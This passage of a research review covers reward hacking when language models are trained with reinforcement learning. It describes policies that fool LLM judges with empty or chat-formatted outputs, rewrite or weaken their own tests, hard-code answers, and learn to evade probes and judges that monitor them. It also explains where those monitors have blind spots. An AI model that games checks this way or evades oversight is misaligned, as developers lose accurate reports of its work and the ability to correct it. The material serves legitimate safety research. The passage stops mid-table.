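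To find out which strings fooled the judges, Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special token, a role name or a word such as "answer" or "yes". Omni-Judge's false acceptances fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but those of Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose judge, fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the formatting of a chat or a grading form, while Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text. This filter is too strict to deploy, since correct solutions often contain the word "answer".

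A single everyday word followed by a comma made the judge Qwen3-30B approve 50% to 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset. The same judge would look nearly perfect on a test set of normal attempts, because it approved at least 99.9% of correct responses and no more than 2% of ordinary wrong ones.

Sanitising the input by stripping special tokens and tidying whitespace did not help Qwen3-30B either. Its false acceptance rate went from 96% to 97%, a difference the researchers attribute to sampling variation. A developer who tested such a filter with Omni-Judge and then switched to Qwen3-30B would have lost nearly all of the filter's benefit. The static score therefore measures the filter and judge together, and does not carry over to another judge.

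Hardening worked much better on Qwen3-30B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct responses and half a mixture of fooling strings and realistic wrong answers. False acceptances fell from 98.3% to 0.4% on strings collected from other model families. The researchers then repeated the string search with a new random seed and kept the 3,954 strings that had not appeared before. The judge's false acceptance rate on these was about 10%, so the rate depended on the set of strings tested. Part of the rise may come from the size of the pool, since a larger pool is more likely to include a string that works.

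The same method failed on Omni-Judge, where the false acceptance rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. The rate fell to 10% when the researchers sorted the training strings into nine kinds and showed the judge each kind equally often. Adding more strings did not always help. One version with 10 training strings had a rate of 4%, while another with 50 had a rate of 99.9%, far worse than with no hardening. Most of the strings added in the larger version belonged to two of the nine kinds.

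### What the policy found in training

Li and colleagues then used the ordinary and hardened versions of Qwen3-30B to provide the reward while training a half-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Each run had 500 steps of 16 outputs, and they counted it as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of the 8,000 outputs. They did ten runs with each judge on MATH (competition problems) and ten on GSM8K (primary-school word problems).

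| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false acceptances per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false acceptances per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Rewarded outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All outputs that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

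This is the best evidence for static tests. The judge that did far better on the fixed strings also did far better against a policy that could search for others. A few disastrous runs inflate the means for the ordinary judge, but the medians fell by more than three quarters on both datasets. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because an output counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it.

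Hardening the judge removed the reward for broken outputs, but the policy sometimes still got worse. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, average output length still fell below 30 words. One GSM8K run ended with outputs averaging zero words, although the judge wrongly approved only 68 outputs in the whole run.

The policy exploited the ordinary judge mainly by submitting empty outputs, which made up 11,594 of the 13,190 false acceptances (88%) across the 20 runs. One GSM8K run accounted for 5,629 of the false acceptances, so this percentage describes the worst runs better than the typical one. The hardened judge approved only 74 empty outputs in its 20 runs.

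The ordinary judge's most damaging weakness in training was to empty responses, which the static pool did not cover. Hardening still removed this weakness. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge generalising from strings that imitate chat formatting.

The change could also be sudden. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, so a check of its outputs at step 149 would have found little wrong. The outputs then shortened rapidly, passed through a phase of repeated programming terms, and were empty by step 170. Of the 216 false acceptances in that run, 200 were empty or nearly empty outputs.

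A filter that rejects empty outputs would take one line of code, and it would have prevented 88% of the false acceptances if the policy's outputs had stayed the same. Nobody tested how the policy would respond to such a filter. Honest attempts might have become the easiest remaining way to earn a reward, or the policy might have moved on to the next shortest text that the judge approves. There is some reason to expect the second outcome, because the policy had already produced 33 outputs of chat-like boilerplate on MATH and more than 200 on GSM8K, and the judge would approve a single everyday word.

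A stronger policy exploited the ordinary judge less. In three MATH runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge wrongly approved 96, 164 and 191 outputs, and 85% of the rewarded outputs were correct. All three runs stayed below the collapse threshold, though one only narrowly. Li and colleagues note that the larger model solves more problems, which gives it another way to earn rewards.

Two further judges spoil the neat match between static scores and training:

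| Judge | Static test: questions on which at least one string worked | Result in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 MATH runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B, hardened | 0.4% (on a separate set of strings) | No MATH run collapsed |
| general-verifier | Under 4% on every dataset | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 49% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset | No collapse |

The verifier called general-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When the policy's solution stopped before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied its own answer and approved the solution. It wrongly accepted about half of the 8,000 outputs in each run. Unfinished solutions were enough to cause this without any special string, and the static test contained no unfinished solutions.

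Omni-Judge failed the static test because of strings that imitate chat formatting, which the small policy never wrote. It rejected the empty and degenerate outputs that the policy did write. This result is reassuring only for this policy, because a model more inclined to write chat formatting might find the weakness, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether it would.

Static tests can also disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that what appears to be the same general-verifier approved one reasoning opener on 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, whereas Li and colleagues' strings did not fool it on any AIME problem. A judge that is rarely fooled in a test may be robust, or the test may have missed its weak points.

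### Judges that agree with people

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with human graders. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.90. Qwen2.5-72B was also right 94% of the time on VerifyBench, a public test of judges. Yet the policy trained against this judge ended up writing only reasoning openers.

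A different fixed test would have shown the risk. When Zhao and colleagues replaced responses with symbols or opening phrases that contained no solution, Qwen2.5-72B approved them 67% of the time on average. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B approved them only 13% of the time, but its agreement with people was lower, at 0.80, so a developer choosing by agreement alone would have picked the 72B model, which was easier to fool.

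A judge can both agree with people and resist empty responses. Zhao and colleagues hardened a 7-billion-parameter judge by adding 20,000 training examples, each only the first sentence of a solution and labelled NO. Its kappa with people was 0.90, and it approved the test's empty symbols and openers, which had been kept out of the training data, only 0.1% of the time. But on Li and colleagues' larger pool, at least one string fooled the published version of this judge on up to 10% of questions.

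In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a more accurate verifier makes a better reward. They used a rule-based program to compare the policy's answers with the answer key, then a language model to review only the answers the program rejected. When the program accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, so nearly all of the opportunity for hacking came from the language model.

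For that second role, they compared an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters, a version they fine-tuned for the task, and a verifier called xVerify. They also built a static attack test from 471 maths problems and 13 kinds of misleading response. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted. Both measures cover only answers that the rule-based program had rejected. The attack column gives results for six representative kinds of attack.

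| Reviewing model | Precision | Recall | Success rate of static attacks | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5% to 26% | No hacking detected |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11% to 35% | Hacked after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0% to 1% | No hacking detected |

Fine-tuning improved both accuracy measures but made the verifier worse to train against. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's reward jumped, but GPT-4o's reward for the same policy's outputs did not, and it later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of nonsense. That policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on six maths benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 reached with the rule-based program alone. A policy trained with the less accurate off-the-shelf model as the verifier reached 57.3.

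The static attack test explains only part of this. Misleading opening phrases fooled the fine-tuned verifier 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning, which fits the result in training. But the rate for gibberish fell from 21% to 11%, and gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy went on to use. Even at an 11% success rate, gibberish is rewarded often enough for training to reinforce it.

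The off-the-shelf model also had considerable weaknesses, but the policy never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to do so. It may also, by chance, never have written a response that worked. Huang and colleagues also gave the question to all the specially trained verifiers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can make a judge much easier to fool. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B's approval of empty responses on MATH fell from 79% to 3%.

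xVerify's results on the fixed test set and in training agreed. It was the most robust verifier in the attack test, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that xVerify gives its verdict directly, so there is no written reasoning for a misleading phrase to influence. The other is that training as a classifier teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text. The first cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' Qwen3-30B judge also gave its verdict directly and approved empty outputs. The second fits both cases better.

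In these results, tests with deliberately misleading responses predicted what happened in training better than accuracy on ordinary responses, which predicted it poorly. However, the tests with misleading responses did not reveal the weakness of general-verifier, and they made Omni-Judge look more immediately dangerous than it was.

### A weak and a strong verifier for rubrics

Many training tasks, unlike maths problems, have no single correct answer. For these tasks, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and a language model, the verifier, decides which criteria the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two verifiers on medical and scientific questions, using three stronger models from different companies as a reference.

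On responses from the untrained policy, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, while the strong verifier wrongly credited about 5% of each.

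The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. Every 25 iterations, they measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three reference models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

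The static test ranked the two verifiers correctly, but it could not have shown that one error rate would climb during training while the other stayed level. The percentages before and during training also can't be compared directly, because the static figures cover all criteria, including the many that a verifier correctly refuses to credit, while the training figures cover only new credits. A verifier that wrongly credits 5% of all criteria can therefore be wrong about a fifth of its new credits during training.

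The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. Both verifiers gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Unlike the empty outputs in Li and colleagues' runs, these weaknesses were already visible in the verifier's ordinary errors. That may be why the static comparison worked so well here.

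The weak verifier's errors also affected the policy's performance on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training. Each combination of verifier and subject had only one main training run, so the exact numbers could differ with another random seed. But the rise in wrong credits recurred when the researchers repeated the medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

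A verifier can accurately apply a poor rubric. After the policy was trained on medical prompts with the strong verifier, the reference models preferred its responses on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's responses on 78% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving things out. Testing how faithfully the verifier applies the rubric would not reveal this problem.

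### Perplexity checks inside the training loop

No published experiment appears to compare training with and without a perplexity filter in front of a reward model or judge. Kale and Dhami trained two models with a perplexity filter, but they used it alongside two other filters and compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. The models got better at judging which tasks they could do, but it is unknown how much of that improvement, if any, came from the perplexity filter.

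*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), about the development of a language model, describes a related check that flags a token as gibberish if it is rare and the model gave it less than one-seventh of the probability it would have in a uniformly random choice from the vocabulary. The developers aborted outputs that contained such tokens. They attribute the tokens to sampling at points where the model is very uncertain and many unlikely tokens together have enough probability that one occasionally gets picked. They suggest excluding extremely unlikely tokens when sampling.

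This check would probably not stop reward hacking for long, because it relies on the probabilities of the model being trained. If gibberish earned a high reward, training would make it more probable, and the check would stop flagging it as it became common. Kale and Dhami avoided this problem by measuring perplexity with the base model, whose probabilities do not change during training.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. Its method penalizes outputs that the initial model, in its default persona, would rarely produce, without setting a threshold or refusing anything. The test was a coding task with a flawed grader, which accepted a solution if a test function written by the policy ran without an error. Without the penalty, the policy cheated in 49.8% of cases under the system prompt used in training. The penalty suppressed cheating, and the policy kept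 its gains in accuracy.

A strong enough ordinary KL penalty also reduced cheating, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The more targeted penalty avoided this problem on this task, where the exploit was something the initial model seldom wrote. Fluent openers and unfinished solutions are much more common, so the same penalty would have less effect on them.

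## What does a policy learn when flagged outputs are penalised or dropped?

The formula for the effective reward implies that a penalty makes refused outputs rarer but does not change the ranking of the outputs that pass. Several researchers have trained language models under these conditions and measured what the models learned, using monitors as the filter rather than classic input filters such as perplexity checks.

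### A monitor that catches every hack

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small coding task around the arithmetic game Countdown. The policy receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that equals the target and uses each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, 44 + 19 + 35 is a correct answer.

The policy receives each problem as two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank space for the expression, and the other contains a test function that checks the answer. The policy returns both files and earns a reward of 1 if its expression passes the test it has returned. The researchers also check the expression against the original problem to get the true reward, which they don't use in ordinary training.

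Because the policy can edit both files, it can earn the reward without solving the problem. It can replace the test with one that accepts anything, remove only the rule that each number must appear once, or make the problem easier by changing the numbers or the target. One policy that could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 changed the target to 175, which it could make.

Only two of eight models learned these hacks when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain a hack. After this fine-tuning and another round of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token. In nearly every case, it cheated by replacing the test.

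The researchers repeated this model's training with a penalty p for hacking. A correct answer earned 1, a hack earned 1 − p, and an output that failed its own test earned 0. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, though larger penalties worked better, and the true reward recovered and kept rising. Telling the policy in the prompt not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking, but it made the policy worse at the task. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40% with the milder one.

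Even the largest penalty left a hack with a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. A calculation not in the paper shows when such a penalty can work. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight. If a group contains seven honest failures and one hack, the hack's advantage is +2.65 at any of the three penalties, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in its reward. The hack's advantage becomes negative only if enough correct answers raise the group's average above the hack's reward. A group with one hack needs two correct answers at the largest penalty and six at the smallest. This may be why larger penalties did better, and it suggests that a mild penalty depends on the policy already being able to solve a fair share of the problems.

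The formula uses the true reward to identify hacks, but developers usually lack the true reward. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a much simpler monitor would work here, because every hack requires editing a file. A program that compares the returned files with the originals would catch every hack. It would also flag a policy that edited a file and still solved the problem, but the policy could not learn a hack that the program misses.

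### The same task with a partial monitor

Ward and colleagues used a monitor with a large blind spot on the same task. It flags every case where the policy replaces a test with one that trivially passes, but it flags no other hacks. They trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, after first fine-tuning it on the same contaminated solutions. After fine-tuning, the model hacked on 4.7% of outputs, through replaced tests (2.0%), removed constraints (1.6%), changed problems (0.8%) and other hacks (the rest).

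Without a penalty, the policy learned to replace the test on most outputs. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test altogether but removed the constraint check on about 26% of outputs. Ward and colleagues tried several penalty sizes and got qualitatively the same result, as the formula for the effective reward predicts.

| | Khalifa and colleagues | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
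| Hacks that incur the penalty | All | Replaced tests only |
| Main hack without a penalty | Replacing the test | Replacing the test |
| Hacking with a penalty | Below 20% | About 26%, by removing the constraint check |
| Effect of a larger penalty | Less hacking | Little change |

The kind of hack that remains is better evidence of the blind spot's effect than a comparison of the two hacking rates, because the models and training settings differ. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, constraint removal rose from 1.6% of outputs to about 26%, while the hack that the monitor could detect disappeared.

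Testing the monitor on a fixed set of hacks could easily have missed the danger. Khalifa and colleagues' unpenalised 7-billion-parameter policy replaced the test in almost all of its hacks, and running Ward and colleagues' monitor on those hacks would have given a detection rate close to 100%. The monitor's blind spot covers behaviour that the policy has little reason to use until a penalty removes the advantage of the more obvious hack.

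Ward and colleagues also asked which model a developer would choose without knowing about the other hacks. They ranked the models by the reward the developer could see, minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. A penalised model came first among those trained without their remedy. It hacked on 28% of outputs, and the monitor would have flagged none of those hacks.

Both the penalty's effects and its gaps carried over to other coding tasks. Ward and colleagues tested the trained models on versions of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCode, where the models could also edit the tests. In the table, *hard-coding* means writing the expected answers to the visible tests into the solution.

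| Hacks as a share of outputs | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trivially passing tests | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| HumanEval, all hacks | 1.4% | 29% | 7% |
| LeetCode, trivially passing tests | 0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| LeetCode, hard-coding | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| LeetCode, all hacks | 11.5% | 63% | 39% |

The penalty almost eliminated trivially passing tests on both benchmarks, including on problems unlike those used in training. Hard-coding on LeetCode was about as common as without the penalty and more than three times as common as before reinforcement learning. Each average covers three training runs, and results varied a lot between runs, but the difference between the two kinds of hack is large.

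The benefit generalised further when the penalty covered every hack. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, Khalifa and colleagues found that raising the penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Most of this cheating was hard-coding, which is impossible in Countdown, so the policy had learned more than to leave the test file alone. The rate on HumanEval was still well above the original model's 3%.

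### One unflagged word

The same shift happened on a much smaller scale in Ward and colleagues' banana task, where the monitor flags three of the four rewarded intensifiers but misses "indeed". Their 135-million-parameter policy used both "indeed" and "actually" frequently when there was no penalty, but settled consistently on "indeed" when there was one.

Before training, about 8% of outputs already contained an intensifier, and in 6.4% of outputs "indeed" was the only one. A behaviour that the monitor misses can be much rarer than this at the start and still be reinforced. In another of the six toy tasks, the policy must repeat a phrase once and earns a bonus for repeating it more often. Initially, only 0.2% of outputs, or one in 500, had a repetition that the monitor misses. Each training step used at least 512 outputs, so the policy would typically have produced about one such output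 per step, which was enough for training to find and reinforce the behaviour.

The other tasks involved sums, sorting numbers, questions about cities, and questions where the policy could earn a bonus by flattering the user. Ward and colleagues trained on all six tasks with a penalty for flagged outputs, and again with flagged outputs dropped from training. Both methods nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of hacks that it could not. The result for dropping outputs fits the gradient calculation, since dropping flagged outputs does not lower the reward for an unflagged hack.

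In a further experiment, the researchers added prompts on which no hack was possible, up to half of the training data. The penalised policies still hacked in five of the six tasks.

A penalty can still help the policy learn the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting task, the policy could not distinguish the prompts where the hack was rewarded from the others, so it copied the unsorted list on every prompt and never learned to sort. Penalising the detectable copies made sorting worthwhile on more prompts, and performance improved slightly.

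### Did the researchers choose tasks on which penalties fail?

Ward and colleagues say they adjusted the toy tasks until an unmonitored policy learned the detectable hack and a penalised one learned the undetectable hack. They wanted to test a remedy called gradient routing, so they needed a setting where penalties fail. Because they gave their monitors simple, fixed blind spots and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice, developers cannot treat the 26% figure as a forecast for an ordinary training run.

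The objection has less force against the explanation of why penalties failed. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code for another purpose, and Ward and colleagues produced the failure in it by restricting what the monitor could see. The toy tasks also vary in how common the hacks are at the start, how the bonus works, and whether it competes with the real task, but in all of them the policy sometimes writes a profitable hack that the monitor misses. A developer who knew of such a hack would presumably fix the monitor, so the practical question is how often real monitors miss hacks that nobody knows about.

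Wong, Engels and Nanda provide some evidence on this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), because they did not design their monitors' blind spots. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, giving 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The policy could also pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned it to do so, but all ten unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking.

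The experiment used two realistic monitors. One was a judge, the language model Qwen3-235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but no hint about the loophole. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations instead of its text. It was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the programming task. A flag from either monitor subtracted 3 points from the policy's reward, as many as a correct solution added.

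Wong and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds. They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions or if the outputs collapsed into useless text. Most runs were hacked under either monitor. Policies trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

This answers part of the objection, because penalties also failed with off-the-shelf kinds of monitor in an environment that the researchers had not chosen for that failure. But they did choose it because it produces hacking, so the result cannot show how often penalties fail on tasks where hacks are rare or hard to find. The two projects are not fully independent, since Wong advised Ward and colleagues on building hackable environments.

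### Random errors and exploitable ones

Wong and colleagues next compared these monitors with artificial ones, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels to give accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the random errors having no pattern for the policy to learn.

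Accuracy can hide an important difference because it combines two kinds of error, missed hacks and wrongly flagged honest attempts. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hack earns an average of 0.8 points against the 90% monitor, since it earns 3.5 if it gets through and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. An honest attempt averages about 1.25 points, assuming that it succeeds 35% of the time and that the monitor wrongly flags one attempt in ten. They made this calculation only for the 90% monitor. The table extends it to the error rates they measured for the realistic monitors before training.

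| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest outputs flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Both realistic monitors missed so many hacks that, before the policy had adapted to them, hacking earned at least as much reward as honest work. The 90% random monitor did better partly because it caught more hacks, so its success is weak evidence about whether the pattern of errors matters. The 70% random monitor is more informative because it started from a much worse position than the judge, with hacking earning far more reward than honest work, yet did at least as well in training. This is consistent with the judge's errors doing more harm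 as the policy learned where they were.

A comparison between two judges supports this more directly. Before training, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had similar accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%), and both caught 67% of hacks and flagged about 4% of honest outputs. During training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy and allowed less hacking. Policies trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Since the judges began with nearly the same error rates, the difference must have arisen during training.

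Among the four judges Wong and colleagues tested, more capable models tended to be more robust, though the researchers consider four too few to be sure. Letting a judge reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

Policies can learn to avoid detection when a monitor's verdict is part of their reward, whether the monitor reads text or is a probe that reads activations. They can do this even though the only feedback they receive is a number. In the first three runs against Qwen3-235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in that training lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs. Training against one judge may therefore also make a second judge, kept as an independent check, less accurate on the policy's outputs.

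### How much the monitor should count

A penalty that is too small or too rare leaves hacking profitable, but a large one gives the policy more reason to avoid detection. To study this trade-off, Wong and colleagues defined *monitor reward dominance*, which compares the size of the monitor's penalty with the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before hacking takes hold:

D = average over steps 0 to 20 of |r_monitor| / ( |r_format| + |r_correct| )

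Here r_monitor is the penalty, r_format is the reward for code that compiles, and r_correct is the reward for passing the tests. In an invented example, the monitor flags 5% of outputs and each flagged output loses 3 points, so the average penalty is 0.15. If all the code compiles and a fifth of it is correct, the rest of the reward averages 1.1, and D is about 0.14.

The researchers varied the monitor's influence by setting the penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution, and by lowering the threshold so that the monitor flagged more outputs. They also replaced the fixed penalty with a *progressive* one, proportional to the monitor's score, or with screening.

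Greater dominance was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65). When penalties were light or rare, the policy hacked anyway and incurred the penalties, with no need to evade detection.

For probes, greater dominance also went with more evasion. Wong and colleagues measured evasion by *representation drift*, the difference between the probe's score on the trained policy's activations and its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Negative drift means that the probe rates the same text as less suspicious after training. Dominance and drift had a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.24. Dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift, compared with about 42% of the variation in hacking, so the evidence that a stronger signal suppresses hacking is much better than the evidence that it causes evasion. The judges' dominance ranged only from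 0 to 0.15, so the researchers did not test its relationship with drift.

Very strong signals could also make the policy degenerate into writing useless answers that were neither correct nor hacks. This happened in 40% of runs with the progressive penalty at double weight. A progressive penalty lowers the reward for nearly every output, including honest attempts. If most attempts in a group fail and the monitor also penalises them, an answer that ignores the problem but looks harmless can get the highest reward. Such collapses were rare overall, affecting 12 of the project's 670 runs.

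When the monitor was a probe, screening stopped representation drift entirely, as the gradient calculation suggests, but the policy still hacked by exploiting errors the probe already had. With a judge as the monitor, screening was no better than a penalty.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen every true hack out of training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They defined a hack as an output that redefines the test function and does not solve the problem. Outputs that redefined the function but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned full reward, so the policy kept learning to redefine the function. Screening never lowered the reward for doing so, whereas a penalty would have discouraged it each time the solution was wrong.

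### What changed with more seeds

Wong, Engels and Nanda published preliminary results for the programming task in December 2025, based on three seeds per setting. Penalties stopped hacking more reliably than screening did. Only one penalised run ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with four screened runs. At the same monitor accuracy, screened runs scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on the programming test. Penalising an honest solution teaches the policy to avoid something harmless, while dropping it only removes a training example.

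The early results were more encouraging than the later ones. With perfect labels, both methods kept hacking below 1%, and with a probe that penalised hacks, all three runs stayed clean. Three runs were too few to show that the method worked reliably, though a developer might reasonably have concluded that it did. A method that fails in four runs out of ten will still succeed in all three about 22% of the time.

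Besides using more seeds, the researchers doubled the length of training to 400 steps and gave the monitors less information. In December, the judge's instructions described the loophole, and the probe was trained on examples of it. In the later paper, the standard judge and probe had to detect a hack without such information. This is closer to the position of a developer who does not yet know what the policy will find, so the later results are more relevant to new training environments.

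The informed kind of probe still suppressed hacking in the later paper. Wong and colleagues trained one on hacks from three unmonitored runs and used it as a penalty, which worked both when they repeated those runs and when they used seven new seeds. On the new seeds, however, representations drifted as much as with the ordinary probe, so the policy was learning to look less suspicious even while it behaved well.

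The project also grew from one environment to three. An intermediate version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical chat in which the policy earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The final paper added the biography task, where the reward gives too much weight to detail. In the ICML abstract, Wong and colleagues reported cutting hacking in these two environments from between 70% and 100% to zero. But the full paper reports that some of the methods reduced hacking to its level before training, and concludes that none removed it completely without some loss of performance.

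### The resulting design advice

Wong and colleagues recommend choosing more capable judges and testing that they are robust and that their errors do not follow a pattern. They advise setting the monitor's threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even if this flags many honest outputs. With probes, they prefer screening to penalties and suggest training on examples from the task itself where possible.

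They also recommend easier training problems. On their easiest set of programming problems, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with 100% on the standard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training did not change the final rates, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. A hack has less of an advantage over the group average when more outputs in the group are correct. For the same reason, Khalifa and colleagues' mild penalties worked only when the policy could already solve many of the problems.

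Wong and colleagues tested this advice in the medical and biography tasks:

| Task and monitor | Result with the ordinary monitor | Change in hacking after the improvements, compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

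In the medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe's threshold was so low that it flagged 48% of harmless outputs in a static test, yet performance fell by only 1.2 points. In the biography task, the improved judge removed the hacking, but the probe barely reduced it. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its static test but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose rapidly during training. Easier problems and screening, two of the recommended changes, made this probe slightly less effective.

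A low threshold can also weaken the monitor without any visible sign. In one programming run with a sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, but at first the probe flagged about 60% of its honest outputs. The policy learned to avoid these false alarms, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of real hacks. It had caught 89% of them before the run, but caught 48% when applied to the trained policy's activations.

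## What do false rejections do to training, compared with false acceptances?

A stricter filter catches more hacks but also rejects more good answers, so the right threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms training. Most of the evidence comes from verifiers that mark answers right or wrong, because few researchers have measured these effects for input filters. That evidence also applies to filters that give rejected outputs a score of zero.

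### Random errors

Random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose that a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers (the false acceptance rate) and rejects a share b of correct ones (the false rejection rate). A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

If a share c of the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is a + J·c. Subtracting this average gives correct answers an average advantage of J·(1 − c) and wrong ones −J·c, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A perfect verifier would give 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply the training signal by J.

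Suppose that a quarter of the answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. J is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. The average reward is 0.7 for correct answers, 0.1 for wrong ones, and 0.25 overall. The average advantages are therefore +0.45 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, instead of the +0.75 and −0.25 that an error-free verifier would give.

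*Rate or Fate?* models this effect over a whole training run. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier; at J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, correct answers die out instead.

To test the model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

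| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
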